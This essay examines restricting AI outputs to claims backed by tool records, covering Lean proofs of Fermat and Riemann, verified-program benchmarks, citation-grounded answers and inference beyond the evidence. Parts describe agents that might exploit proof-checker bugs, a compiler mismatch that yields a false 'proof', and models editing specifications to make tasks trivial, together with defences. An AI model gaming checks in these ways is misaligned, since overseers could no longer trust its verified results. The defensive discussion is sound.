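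The agents also relied on judgements that no proof checker could confirm, such as how long a step would take. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. Such estimates helped the agents choose what to work on, and a rule requiring tool support for every reasoning step would have prohibited them.

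### Checking that the theorem is the right one

When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one agent warned the team against announcing it. The agent wrote that the honest wording was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check" until someone had rechecked the whole proof. The platform had compiled each proof separately and assumed the statements it relied on. Each record therefore supported only the claim that one statement followed from others. Proving the theorem required all 29,511 records to connect without gaps or circular reasoning.

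The team recompiled every proof the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. They set the build to fail if the final theorem depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, or on a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

As in EG-VAR, a valid proof could still have established the wrong claim, for example if the agents had defined powers unusually. The team therefore used Comparator, a program from the Lean Focused Research Organization. It compares the proved statement with one in a reference file that can use only Mathlib's definitions, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. The two statements matched. The team's build also derived Mathlib's own version of the theorem. The proof was also accepted by nanoda, a second kernel written independently in another programming language.

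The final statement needs this care because no later step depends on it. If an intermediate statement is false, the proof software will reject any attempted proof of it. If it is true but too weak, the next step will usually fail. A final statement that is too weak causes no such failure, so only a comparison with a trusted version can reveal the problem. Trusted versions exist for famous theorems, but usually not for new conjectures or questions that users ask in ordinary language. In those cases, the translation errors that Ren found with tables can happen here too.

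Intermediate results can also mislead anyone who cites them by name. The proof uses theorems by Mazur, Kenneth Ribet and others, but the agents proved only the special cases they needed. According to the project's documentation, none of these "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". A gate that matched names could still release the claim "Claude has formalized Ribet's theorem" and cite a file that passed every check.

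A proof of this kind also explains very little to readers. The team removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and published the files without comments. When asked to assess the proof two weeks later, Claude listed "not readable as mathematics" as one of the proof's faults. About 40% of the theorem statements in the files repeat another statement word for word. A full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, and moving to a newer version of Lean required repairing 19% of the files individually.

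The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, though he called it an extraordinary achievement of formalization and said that work of this kind was now robust enough to build on. Mathematicians already had Wiles's explanation of why the theorem is true, so they lost little in this case.

### The Riemann hypothesis at two lengths

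The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib's version states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is a technicality, needed because the zeta function has no value there but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

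In mid-November 2026, a gate that required proof could have released only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. A team had used Lean to check the hypothesis for zeros whose imaginary part is at most 100 million. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quotes the team's figures of 240 million lines of code and over 240,000 hours of processor time on a supercomputer. The gate would have had to block "the Riemann hypothesis is true", although the claim was true and many mathematicians believed it. It could still have released theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…".

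On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude that covers every zero. The proof is about 17 million lines long, a fraction of the length of the partial check. The length of a proof evidently depends much more on the argument someone has found than on how much the theorem covers.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. Their joint statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists four criteria:

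1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's files without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, including Lean's own kernel, accepted the proof.

The checkers worked on an export of the raw proof steps, which contains nothing that can run. Lean source files can run code while they compile, so a malicious file might in principle tamper with a check.

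Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks of both proofs. The build times below come from *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

| | Original | Compact version |
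|---|---|---|
| Lines | About 17 million | About 76,000 |
| Files checked | 175,187 | 794 |
| Time to build | 21 hours on a large cloud machine | 1–2 hours on a 12-core computer |
| Axioms | Lean's three standard ones | The same three |

The compact version is more than 200 times shorter, but it doesn't make the theorem any more certain. Rubinstein found the five main theorem statements identical in both versions, and both passed every check. Length mainly affects who can check the proof. A mathematician can build the compact version on an ordinary computer in an afternoon, while the original needs hardware that few people own.

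Automatic tidying could not have achieved this. Jay reports that volunteers who tried to delete unused code from the original could remove at most about 8%, and that their trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the original, and the rest built the mathematical tools it needed. But that 6.6% is still over a million of the 17 million lines, about 15 times the length of the entire compact version, so the rewriting must have shortened the argument as well as the tools. The length of a first machine-written proof is therefore a poor guide to how long the proof needs to be.

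Line counts are also a poor guide to how long a kernel needs to check the exported steps. Sutherland (2026) timed several checkers on the original version in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One of them, con-leche, accepted the full export in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took 28 minutes on 80. Lean's own kernel, which uses one thread, was still running when Sutherland posted these results. Rubinstein's run of six kernels on the compact version took five hours. Most of the difference between minutes and hours comes from the checking program and the hardware.

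In Sutherland's tests, another checker, lean4lean, stopped at its default step limit on five of the 175,187 files, but accepted all five after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche declined the proof because they did not support one of its definitions. A gate that treated every result other than acceptance as a rejection would have withheld the theorem, so its records need to distinguish "invalid" from "unfinished" and "unsupported".

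Explaining the proof took longer than certifying it. Alpöge called the argument "incredibly long at the moment" and expected others to simplify it massively. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide for human readers. By November 22 the guide had 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proved in full. So for a short time, mathematicians had a certified theorem and only a partial account of why it holds. Sernau's team also posted a more readable edition of the rewritten proof, with documentation. At about 300,000 lines, it is four times as long as the compact edition.

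### Bugs in proof checkers

Kleppmann described the proof checker as a small program that is itself verified. Lean's kernel was small, but nobody had finished verifying it. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who develops software for Lean, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and a short spike of bug discoveries followed in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent faced with a difficult proof might look for a checker bug to exploit instead of a proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked to.

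One defence is to run several checkers written by different people, because a false proof would then have to pass all of them. Breitner built con-leche as a stronger defence. It comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The Riemann proof became public just after Breitner finished con-leche.

An error outside the kernel can also produce a convincing false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a proof of the theorem that is a few lines long and carries Lean's blue check marks. The security company found the bug behind it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug affects a function that extracts part of a text. If a program requests one character at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned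 the whole text.

Lean lets a proof settle some questions by running compiled code and trusting the answer. Trail of Bits used a definition to prove that a piece of data was empty, then used the compiled code for that definition to prove that it was not. Any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from this contradiction.

Lean's kernel had worked correctly, and a list of the proof's assumptions revealed the trick. The list included the three standard axioms and a fourth that represented trust in the compiler. A gate that allowed only the standard axioms would block the false proof, even if it had passed every check mark. The original Riemann proof used Lean 4.33.1, one of the affected versions, but it cannot have relied on the bug because its theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

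### What a proof about a program proves

The same software can check programs. A specification states formally what a program should do. A proof shows that the program meets its specification for every permitted input, whereas a test tries only some of them.

A careless specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers might require only that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The checker will accept a very short proof that the program meets the specification.

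Suppose the specification also requires every number from the input to appear in the output. Given 3, 1, 3, a program can still meet this specification by returning 1, 3, which loses one of the 3s. A sound specification requires the output to be in order and to contain each number exactly as many times as the input does.

A model could meet that specification with a program that takes the numbers one by one and inserts each in its place among those already sorted. The proof relies on an invariant, a fact that remains true after each round. Here the invariant is that the numbers processed so far are in order, with none lost or added. Once the program has processed every number, the invariant is exactly what the specification requires.

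Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, found real cases like the empty list. They collected 12,504 specifications, many of which a language model had translated from one programming language to another. They inspected a random sample by hand and found a handful with trivial solutions, because either the translation had lost a requirement or the specification's writer had left one out. In such a case, a gate can correctly release "this program meets its specification", but "this program sorts lists" would be false.

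A model that can edit the specification can make its own task easier. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against this when writing programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification. Ordinary software checks that every original requirement is still there and rejects commands that tell Dafny to assume something without proof. Dafny then checks the program. Finally, a language model looks for subtler tricks, such as a redefined term that makes a requirement trivially true. This model may mistakenly block a good program or miss a trick, but it cannot approve a program that Dafny has rejected.

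### How often models can write verified programs

Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write both a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification, a task they call vericoding. In September 2025, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. Models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. Adding ordinary-language descriptions to the specifications made no significant difference.

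The three figures are not directly comparable across languages. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers that fill in many proof steps, while in Lean the model has to supply more of them. The Lean collection also included thousands of tasks from a source that the other two lacked, and these tasks often required several functions and a proof that the functions work together. Still, a gate that released only verified programs would have released nothing for almost three quarters of the Lean tasks.

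Bursuc and colleagues found that models' success rate in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% within a year on an easier kind of task, writing only the proof for an existing program.

By mid-2026, Breen and colleagues had translated 250 harder problems, taken from programming competitions, into Dafny, each with a formal specification. A language model compared the specifications with the original problems and flagged 14 that did not match in meaning, which the team corrected. GPT-5.5 produced a verified program for 11.6% of the problems on its first attempt. AxDafny, which gives the model up to 20 attempts and feeds it Dafny's error messages, succeeded on 56.4%. Its success rate was 75% on easy problems, 52% on medium ones and 28% on hard ones.

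With one attempt per problem, an AI allowed to give only answers that the proof software accepted would have withheld an answer to nearly nine problems in ten. Repeated attempts cut this to fewer than half, so many of the first-attempt failures were due to too little computation. The remaining failures do not show that the problems are unsolvable, since the success rate was still rising with the number of attempts.

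### Correct programs that run out of time

Breen and colleagues then translated the verified programs into Python and ran them on the competition's original tests, which limit time and memory. Of the 52 verified programs for medium problems, only 6 passed.

| Result on the original tests | Easy problems | Medium problems |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 32 | 6 |
| Ran out of time | 39 | 44 |
| Ran out of memory | 4 | 2 |
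| Total verified | 75 | 52 |

None of the 127 programs failed because of a wrong answer. The proofs guaranteed what the specifications required, which generally did not include speed or memory use. In the sorting example, a program could meet even the sound specification by trying every possible order of the list until it found a sorted one. But 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so at a billion orders per second the program could need 77 years.

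Breen and colleagues note that agents searching for a proof can choose implementations that are easier to verify but inefficient. For example, a program that compares every item with every other is slow but often has a short proof. A faster program may rely on a clever data structure, and each property of that structure needs its own proof.

Some of the slowness came from the translation into Python, where Dafny's sets and lookup tables run more slowly than Python's own. The team only partly corrected for this. They did not measure how many of the 44 medium programs would have finished in time in a faster language, so the test can't show whether programs were slow because of their methods or because of the translation.

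A specification can cover speed too. The programmer adds a counter that goes up with each step and requires it to stay below a limit that depends on the size of the input. The model then has more to prove, and the proof still doesn't guarantee that the program will finish within a given number of seconds.

Another option is to run the tests and cite the result. The record would support "this program finished these tests within two seconds on this machine", which is often what a user wants to know. But running time varies between runs, so a timed test is not strictly deterministic. If the gate accepted only repeatable outputs, the AI would have to report the number of instructions executed instead, or leave out the running time.

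### From the proof to the running program

A proof usually concerns a program's source code, but a computer runs the compiled version. The bug that Trail of Bits found makes the two behave differently. A programmer could prove in Lean that a request for text at a distant position returns nothing, then compile the verified program and find that it returns the entire text, which would be a leak if the text were private.

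The compiled function also had a memory-safety problem, the kind of fault that can crash a program or let an attacker read data. Lean's developers merged a fix for that problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. A check of the program's axioms would not have helped, because the proof about the source code would have been valid and the fault was in the compiled code.

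Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about compiled code, which avoid this dependence on the compiler. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Such testing can find crashes but cannot rule them out. The proofs cover every input up to a set size.

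Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it had to patch some of them before a proof could succeed. In those cases the proof applies to the patched version. If a gate released the claim "this library is safe" to someone running the old version, the proof behind that claim would be valid, but for different code from the code they are running.

The proofs are also limited to test programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V, a family of processor designs that most laptops do not use. They show, for example, that such a program cannot crash with a memory error, but not that the library computes the right result or is safe in a program that runs several tasks at once. They depend on a formal description of how the processor behaves, so a program could still fail on a real chip that behaves differently.

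Verifying software can require very long proofs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Before AI wrote proofs, people measured the burden as lines of proof per line of program. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of 8 for CompCert, a verified compiler. For seL4, the core of an operating system, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives a ratio of 23 (200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of program) and 20 person-years of work.

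The seL4 team thus produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years, but this figure greatly overstates the work Claude saved, because machine-written proofs can be far longer than necessary. If these proofs could be shortened as much as the Riemann proof was, about 800,000 lines would remain, which would take 80 person-years. The seL4 proof also establishes more, since it shows that the program does what its specification requires, not only that it avoids certain crashes.

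Users can leave the 180 million lines to a kernel, but they need to read the statement that each proof establishes, including the processor, the input size and the library version. This takes a minute for a sorting program. A complete specification for a web browser or a payroll system could run to thousands of lines, and someone would have to decide whether it described what the users wanted.

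## Answers built from quotations and citations

Few questions people ask have a formal specification. Someone asking how often to check their blood sugar needs information that exists only as ordinary prose, so an AI usually cites a search engine, and the tool record is a passage from a web page. This record proves less than a proof file does, because it shows only that the page contained certain words when the system fetched it. A gate can check whether the answer follows from those words.

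### Citing before writing and citing afterwards

For their 2024 study of cited answers, Worledge and colleagues built a system that picks its quotations before it writes the final answer. It works in five steps:

1. Software takes the text of the top 50 Google results for the question and cuts it into snippets of about 1,000 characters.
2. A retrieval model selects the ten snippets most relevant to the question.
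3. A language model, GPT-4, writes an answer out of word-for-word quotations from the snippets, adding a few linking words.
4. Ordinary software finds each quotation in the snippets by matching the text.
5. For looser answers, GPT-4 rewrites the quoted answer and lists the quotations that support each sentence.

The fourth step needs no interpretation, because a quotation either appears in a snippet or doesn't. The fifth step does need interpretation, because GPT-4 selects which quotations support its new sentence, and a gate would have to check that selection.

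The team compared this with a system in which GPT-4 answered from memory and a Google service called Vertex then looked for passages to support each sentence. Vertex often found passages that were on the right topic but didn't support the sentence. For example, one sentence explained why people use plain English, but one of its citations was just an instruction, in a style guide for international standards documents, to make those documents easy to understand. About two thirds of the wrong citations the team examined from this system were of this kind.

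Citing afterwards also works badly for sentences that need two sources. "Z is X's maternal grandfather" follows from one page that names X's mother and another that names her father, but from neither page alone. Software that tests pages one at a time will reject both, and testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. A system that starts from quotations has a much shorter list to search.

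### Usefulness and coverage

Worledge and colleagues tested seven systems on 480 questions, which included real Google searches, requests for explanations suited to a third-grader, questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages, and requests for medical advice. The researchers timed 31 trained annotators as they rated how fluent and useful each answer seemed and checked its citations. The models are now old, but the comparison between levels is still informative because most of the systems answered from the same quotations.

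| Kind of answer | Average length in words | Sentences without full support |
|---|---|---|
| Search extracts | 236 | Not applicable |
| Quoted | 57 | 10% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 11% |
| Entailed | 33 | 15% |
| Free, rewritten from quotations | 38 | 24% |
| Free, with citations added afterwards | 34 | 57% |
| Google Gemini | 48 | 83% |

Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% from extracts to free answers, while coverage fell by as much as half. The 200% is hard to interpret because ratings ran from 1 to 3. Unless the team rescaled them, an average rise that large would require every extract to get a 1 and every free answer a 3. The annotators also judged only whether an answer seemed to address the question concisely and in a suitable style. Many lacked the knowledge to check the facts, so a convincing wrong answer could get full marks.

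Loosening the rule from quotation to entailment lowered coverage by only about five percentage points. Most of the decline came at later steps, and much of it probably depended on whether a system started from quotations or added citations afterwards. Of the two GPT-4 systems that could write freely, the one that started from quotations left 24% of its sentences without full support, compared with 57% for the one that added citations afterwards. Readers found Gemini, which also wrote freely and added some of its citations afterwards, about as useful as the entailed answers, but its coverage was far worse.

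Citing first led to more refusals when the system had to find its own sources. The system that cited first declined 44 of 300 sampled questions, while GPT-4 citing afterwards declined 4. In 32 of the 44 cases the search had found nothing relevant, and in the other 12 GPT-4 declined although the sources addressed the question. When the researchers supplied suitable sources, the system that cited first answered all 300 sampled questions. Most of the refusals therefore came from failed searches, which a better search tool could reduce without changing the rule.

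### What entailment recovers

One test question was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four quotations about the films and their directors, so readers had to work out the answer themselves. The paraphrased version restated the same facts. The entailed version began with "No" and explained that one director was Argentine and the other British.

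Of the quoted answers to such questions that missed the top usefulness rating, just over half gave the premises without the conclusion. Across all kinds of question, 65% of the quoted answers that missed the top rating reached it after paraphrasing, and 90% reached it after rewriting at the entailed level. A gate that admits entailed claims therefore keeps most of the usefulness that answers lose when they only quote.

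Entailment also allows a system to leave things out, whereas a paraphrase has to preserve all the information in its source. When asked how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the system produced nine quotations totalling 143 words, including a description of how to put a drop of blood on a test strip. The entailed answer covered the main points in 68 words.

The shorter answer shows how condensing can change the meaning. The source recommended a laboratory test at least twice a year "or as often as he recommends", meaning the doctor. The entailed answer dropped that condition. It also described readings taken every five minutes by a sensor as "real-time" tracking, which slightly overstates the source. A strict gate might reject that word, and the reader would lose very little.

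Exact quotations can still mislead. Only 3 of 1,383 citations in the quoted answers failed to support their text, but in all three the system had taken the words out of context. A gate that only matches text would have approved one answer about property rights in India that quoted an option from a multiple-choice question as if it were a statement of fact.

### Right answers with incomplete citations

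The entailed answer about the two directors cites three of the four quotations and omits the one that describes Enrique Dawi as Argentine. One of the cited quotations calls the film Argentine, but that doesn't establish the director's nationality. A strict gate would have to withhold the answer, even though it is right and the evidence for it is in the system's files.

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, distinguish this problem from wrong answers. In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date but cites only the second document has answered correctly without citing all the evidence.

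One study gave 18 models 20 documents per question and measured what share of the necessary documents each model cited when it answered correctly. GPT-5.2 always cited the necessary document when one was enough. When a question needed two to four Wikipedia paragraphs, it cited 87% of them on average, the best result of any model tested. At least one in eight of these correct answers therefore lacked a necessary citation, and a gate that required complete evidence would have blocked them. Smaller models did much worse. Llama 3.2 1B cited the necessary document in only 41% of its correct answers to the simplest questions.

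This part of the gross loss is avoidable because the model has already received the documents that contain the missing evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych recovered some of that evidence by combining the model's own citations with citations from a search program and from attention, the weights a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. This improved citation by at least 5% on average compared with using the model's citations alone. A gate could run a similar search for missing evidence before withholding an answer.

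### What happens when software insists on citations

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested how enforcement affects the answers themselves. Their system, FullCite, requires a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation after every claim. They tried three ways of getting these from two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B:

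- The prompt asks for citations, but nothing enforces them.
- Software repairs the quotations afterwards. If a quotation is nearly right, the software replaces it with the closest passage in the cited document.
- Software restricts each next word as the model writes, so that the model can produce only a valid citation and can quote only words that appear in the document.

The results on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, depended heavily on the type of question:

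| Question type | No citations | Requested only | Repaired afterwards | Restricted while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| Short fact | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| List | 30.7 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| Summary | 27.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 39.9 |

Scores run from 0 to 100. For yes-or-no questions, they combine performance on "yes" and "no" answers. For the rest, they measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. Enforcement raised the scores for facts, lists and summaries, but answers that stay close to their sources may share more wording with the reference without being more correct. The score of 38.6 for yes-or-no questions without citations is suspiciously low, since random guessing would usually do better.

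Enforcement lowered the score on yes-or-no questions by 12 to 18 points compared with a simple request, and on ExpertQA, a set of questions from 32 fields, by 12 to 22 points. The models tended to answer these questions directly and cite nothing, so Yeginbergen and colleagues regard the higher score without enforcement as a failure to cite rather than good performance. That is reasonable if the task is to give answers with sources. But the points still count as a loss from enforcement, because they represent correct answers that the user would otherwise have received.

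The clearest loss was on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. FullCite replaced about 40% of answers with refusals because the model failed to produce valid citations after three retries. The score fell from 26.7 with requested citations to 15.3 with repair and 12.5 with restricted writing.

Ordinary questions would probably cause more refusals. The team had already discarded about 350 questions from ASQA and 500 from ExpertQA because the documents gave only background information. One question was who won the American Civil War battle of Philippi, and its document was a short biography of a general who served there. A larger model might follow the citation format more reliably, but it still couldn't quote a result that the document doesn't contain.

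### How accurate are the claims without a source?

Withholding a claim is a loss only if the claim is true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers recent evidence on this from 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 users. The researchers split answers that used web search into single claims and checked each one against the pages the system had cited, then against pages it had retrieved but not cited.

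Citations placed directly after a claim supported 30% to 46% of claims. Between 14% and 53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had support only in a page that the system had retrieved and not cited. Some 15% to 20% or more had no support in any of the pages. Language models then rated how factual the claims were, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Platform | Supported by the citation after the claim | Supported only by an uncited page | No supporting page |
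|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Claims supported by uncited pages were rated almost as highly as those supported by cited pages. A gate that checked only the citations would reject these claims, although software could keep most of them by adding the missing link. Claims with no supporting page had the lowest ratings on every platform, but the ratings were not low enough to suggest that most of these claims were false, so withholding them would remove true claims as well as errors.

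We can't tell from an average rating of 2.84 how many of the unsourced claims were right and how many were wrong. If the ratio is close to the one in Basu's test, about five right for every two wrong, blocking unsourced claims breaks even when one wrong claim does as much harm as two and a half right ones do good. That threshold is easily met in medicine but hard to meet in a pub quiz.

These ratings may be imprecise. When three people rated the factuality of 30 whole answers, they usually came within a point of each other, but their agreement was almost exactly what chance would produce. The models that rated single claims could search the web, which may have favoured claims that many pages repeat. Amani and colleagues also used different rating models for different platforms, so Grok's higher scores don't show that it is more accurate than ChatGPT.

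The rule would also affect answers the model gives without searching. In a separate experiment with 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat answered 860 without searching, and these answers averaged 3.97 for factuality, compared with 3.50 for the 140 where it searched. The other three models showed the same pattern. The models presumably searched when a question was hard, so the gap doesn't show that searching made answers worse. But a rule that withheld every answer without a tool record would remove some of the most accurate ones.

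Such a gate could require a search every time. This would recover many of these answers, but it would take more computation and might not make the answers better. Switching search off lowered GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score from 3.50 to 2.81 on the 140 prompts for which it had chosen to search. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, switching search off slightly raised the score, from 3.29 to 3.41, on the 825 prompts for which it had searched.

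### Letting a model cite its own memory

A model may have learned a fact in training but have no page to cite for it. One question in the study by Worledge and colleagues asked who played Jack's mother in the television comedy *30 Rock*. The quoted answer described the role and the award "she" won for it, but never named her. When GPT-4 was free to add information, it supplied the name Elaine Stritch. The name was also in the retrieved pages, so a better choice of quotation would have solved the problem here, but often no retrieved page has the answer.

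Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, propose that the model should then write a short passage from memory, mark it as its own knowledge, add a confidence score, and cite it in its answer. To train the model to give sensible scores, they had it write several passages about each question and set the target confidence to the share of passages that contained the right answer.

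They tested this on questions that the model could answer from memory but whose answers appeared in none of the five retrieved documents. A version of Llama 3.1 70B trained this way got 76% right, while two methods that could cite only documents got 53% and 56%. The choice of questions favours self-citation, since the model was known to have the relevant knowledge. But the comparison also understates what a strict gate would lose, because the documents can't have supported most of the answers that the document-only methods got right, and the gate would have withheld those too.

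A model that cites passages from its own memory breaks the rule, however useful the practice may be. The model writes both the claim and the evidence, so if it has learned something false, it can write a false passage and then cite it correctly. A gate that checks claims against evidence could confirm only that the two agree.

The label can also be wrong about where the information came from. Shen and colleagues looked at questions whose answers were in the documents but not in the model's own knowledge. Depending on the method and model, 5% to 15% of the passages marked as the model's own knowledge contained the answer, presumably because the model had rewritten a document. The researchers call this plagiarism but did not penalize it, reasoning that a good rewrite may help the user.

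The confidence scores are more promising. For the trained models, they differed from actual accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. A designer could release self-cited claims only when confidence exceeds a threshold, and set that threshold higher where errors do more harm. This would be a version of labelled inference, in which the reader relies on the model's record of accuracy rather than on a source.

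### The time readers need to check a citation

Checking a citation takes time even when the citation is correct. Worledge and colleagues timed how long annotators took to decide whether the cited passages supported a sentence. Paraphrasing the quotations raised this time by more than 40%, and sentences from the system that wrote freely and added citations afterwards took up to three times as long as quoted ones. Looser sentences took longer to check even when the cited passages fully supported them, so poor citations were not the only cause.

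Looser sentences take longer to check partly because they tend to combine more sources. Quoted answers had about 1.2 citations per cited sentence, compared with 3.1 for the system that wrote freely and added citations afterwards. Wording also matters, since Gemini gave only one citation per sentence but its sentences still took longer to check than those of the systems that started from quotations.

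A gate could save readers this effort if they trusted its checks. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation's words are in the source, so the reader only has to consider the context. But another language model usually checks whether the source entails a sentence written in ordinary prose, and a cautious reader may want to repeat that check.

Better displays can make that work more productive. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built a tool for answers about scientific research. When a reader clicks on a sentence, the tool splits it into separate claims and counts the excerpts that support or contradict each one. It draws these excerpts from every source in the answer, not only those cited in the sentence, so a reader can find contrary evidence that a gate checking only for support would miss. If an excerpt reports another paper's finding, the reader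 can open excerpts from that paper too.

Fifteen doctoral, medical and master's students each reviewed one claim with this tool and another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.0 with the new tool and 2.9 with the chatbot. Participants also recognized more of the evidence afterwards with the new tool (51%) than with the chatbot (17%), though the researchers had picked the test items from the new tool's list.

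The tool is too slow to add to existing answer engines, and the researchers had to find some of the papers by hand. Participants also had ten minutes for each claim. At that pace, reviewing an answer with a dozen claims would take two hours.

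## Inference that goes beyond the tool outputs

Suppose a table gives sales of 120 for the first quarter and 108 for the second. A reader would not find the claim "demand is weakening" in that table, however long they spent checking. A gate that allows only claims entailed by the tool output lets through some conclusions drawn from these figures and blocks others.

### Which inferences pass

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) divides inferences into deduction, induction and abduction. In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Induction and abduction are ampliative, meaning that their conclusions go beyond the premises. Induction relies only on observed frequencies, while abduction, or inference to the best explanation, relies on which hypothesis would best explain the evidence. Causal claims and predictions usually rest on induction, abduction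 or both.

| Inference | Claim | Does it pass? | What else fits 120 and 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | "Sales fell 10%" | Yes | Nothing |
| Deduction | "Sales have not risen every quarter" | Yes | Nothing |
| Generalization | "Sales fall every second quarter" | No | This year was an exception |
| Best explanation | "Demand is weakening" | No | Stock ran out |
| Cause | "The April price rise cut sales" | No | A rival opened in April |
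| Prediction | "Third-quarter sales will be below 108" | No | Sales recover in July |

Under the gate, a general claim is easier to refute than to establish. A single fall refutes "sales rise every quarter", but ten years of second-quarter falls do not establish "sales fall in the second quarter of every year", because next year may differ. The gate would allow only a summary of those ten years. Similarly, Lipton (2000) says in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that evidence sometimes contradicts a scientific hypothesis outright, but most judgements about evidence are not deductive.

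The discovery of Neptune depended on an inference that went beyond deduction. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the orbit predicted from Newton's theory and the assumption that there were no further planets. If the observations and calculations were right, it followed that either the theory or the assumption was false. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier inferred that there was an eighth planet, because Newton's theory had been too successful to give up easily. Other astronomers soon found it. An entailment gate would have allowed the claim that either the theory or the assumption was false, but it would have blocked the claim that there was an eighth planet until someone had seen it.

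More records can narrow the possible explanations. If the order database shows 1,200 orders in the first quarter and 1,080 in the second, at the same average value, then the whole fall in sales came from fewer orders. This arithmetic rules out smaller orders as the source, but it doesn't explain why there were fewer orders. The system could check the known explanations one by one, but the best of them may still be what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot", because the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of.

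New records can also undo a conclusion that the tool outputs support but don't entail. Weakening demand may be the best explanation for a 10% fall in sales until a stock report shows that the warehouse was empty for most of May. The 10% fall itself still follows from the two sales figures. A system that makes both kinds of claim therefore has to recheck its explanations when new data arrive, but it has to recheck a deduction only if someone corrects the figures behind it.

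### Why a gate has to trust some inferences

A designer might hope to avoid trusting any inference by putting the rules of inference on record too. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, shows why this fails. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a step from Euclid:

- (A) If two things both equal a third, they equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle both equal a third length.
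- (Z) Those two sides equal each other.

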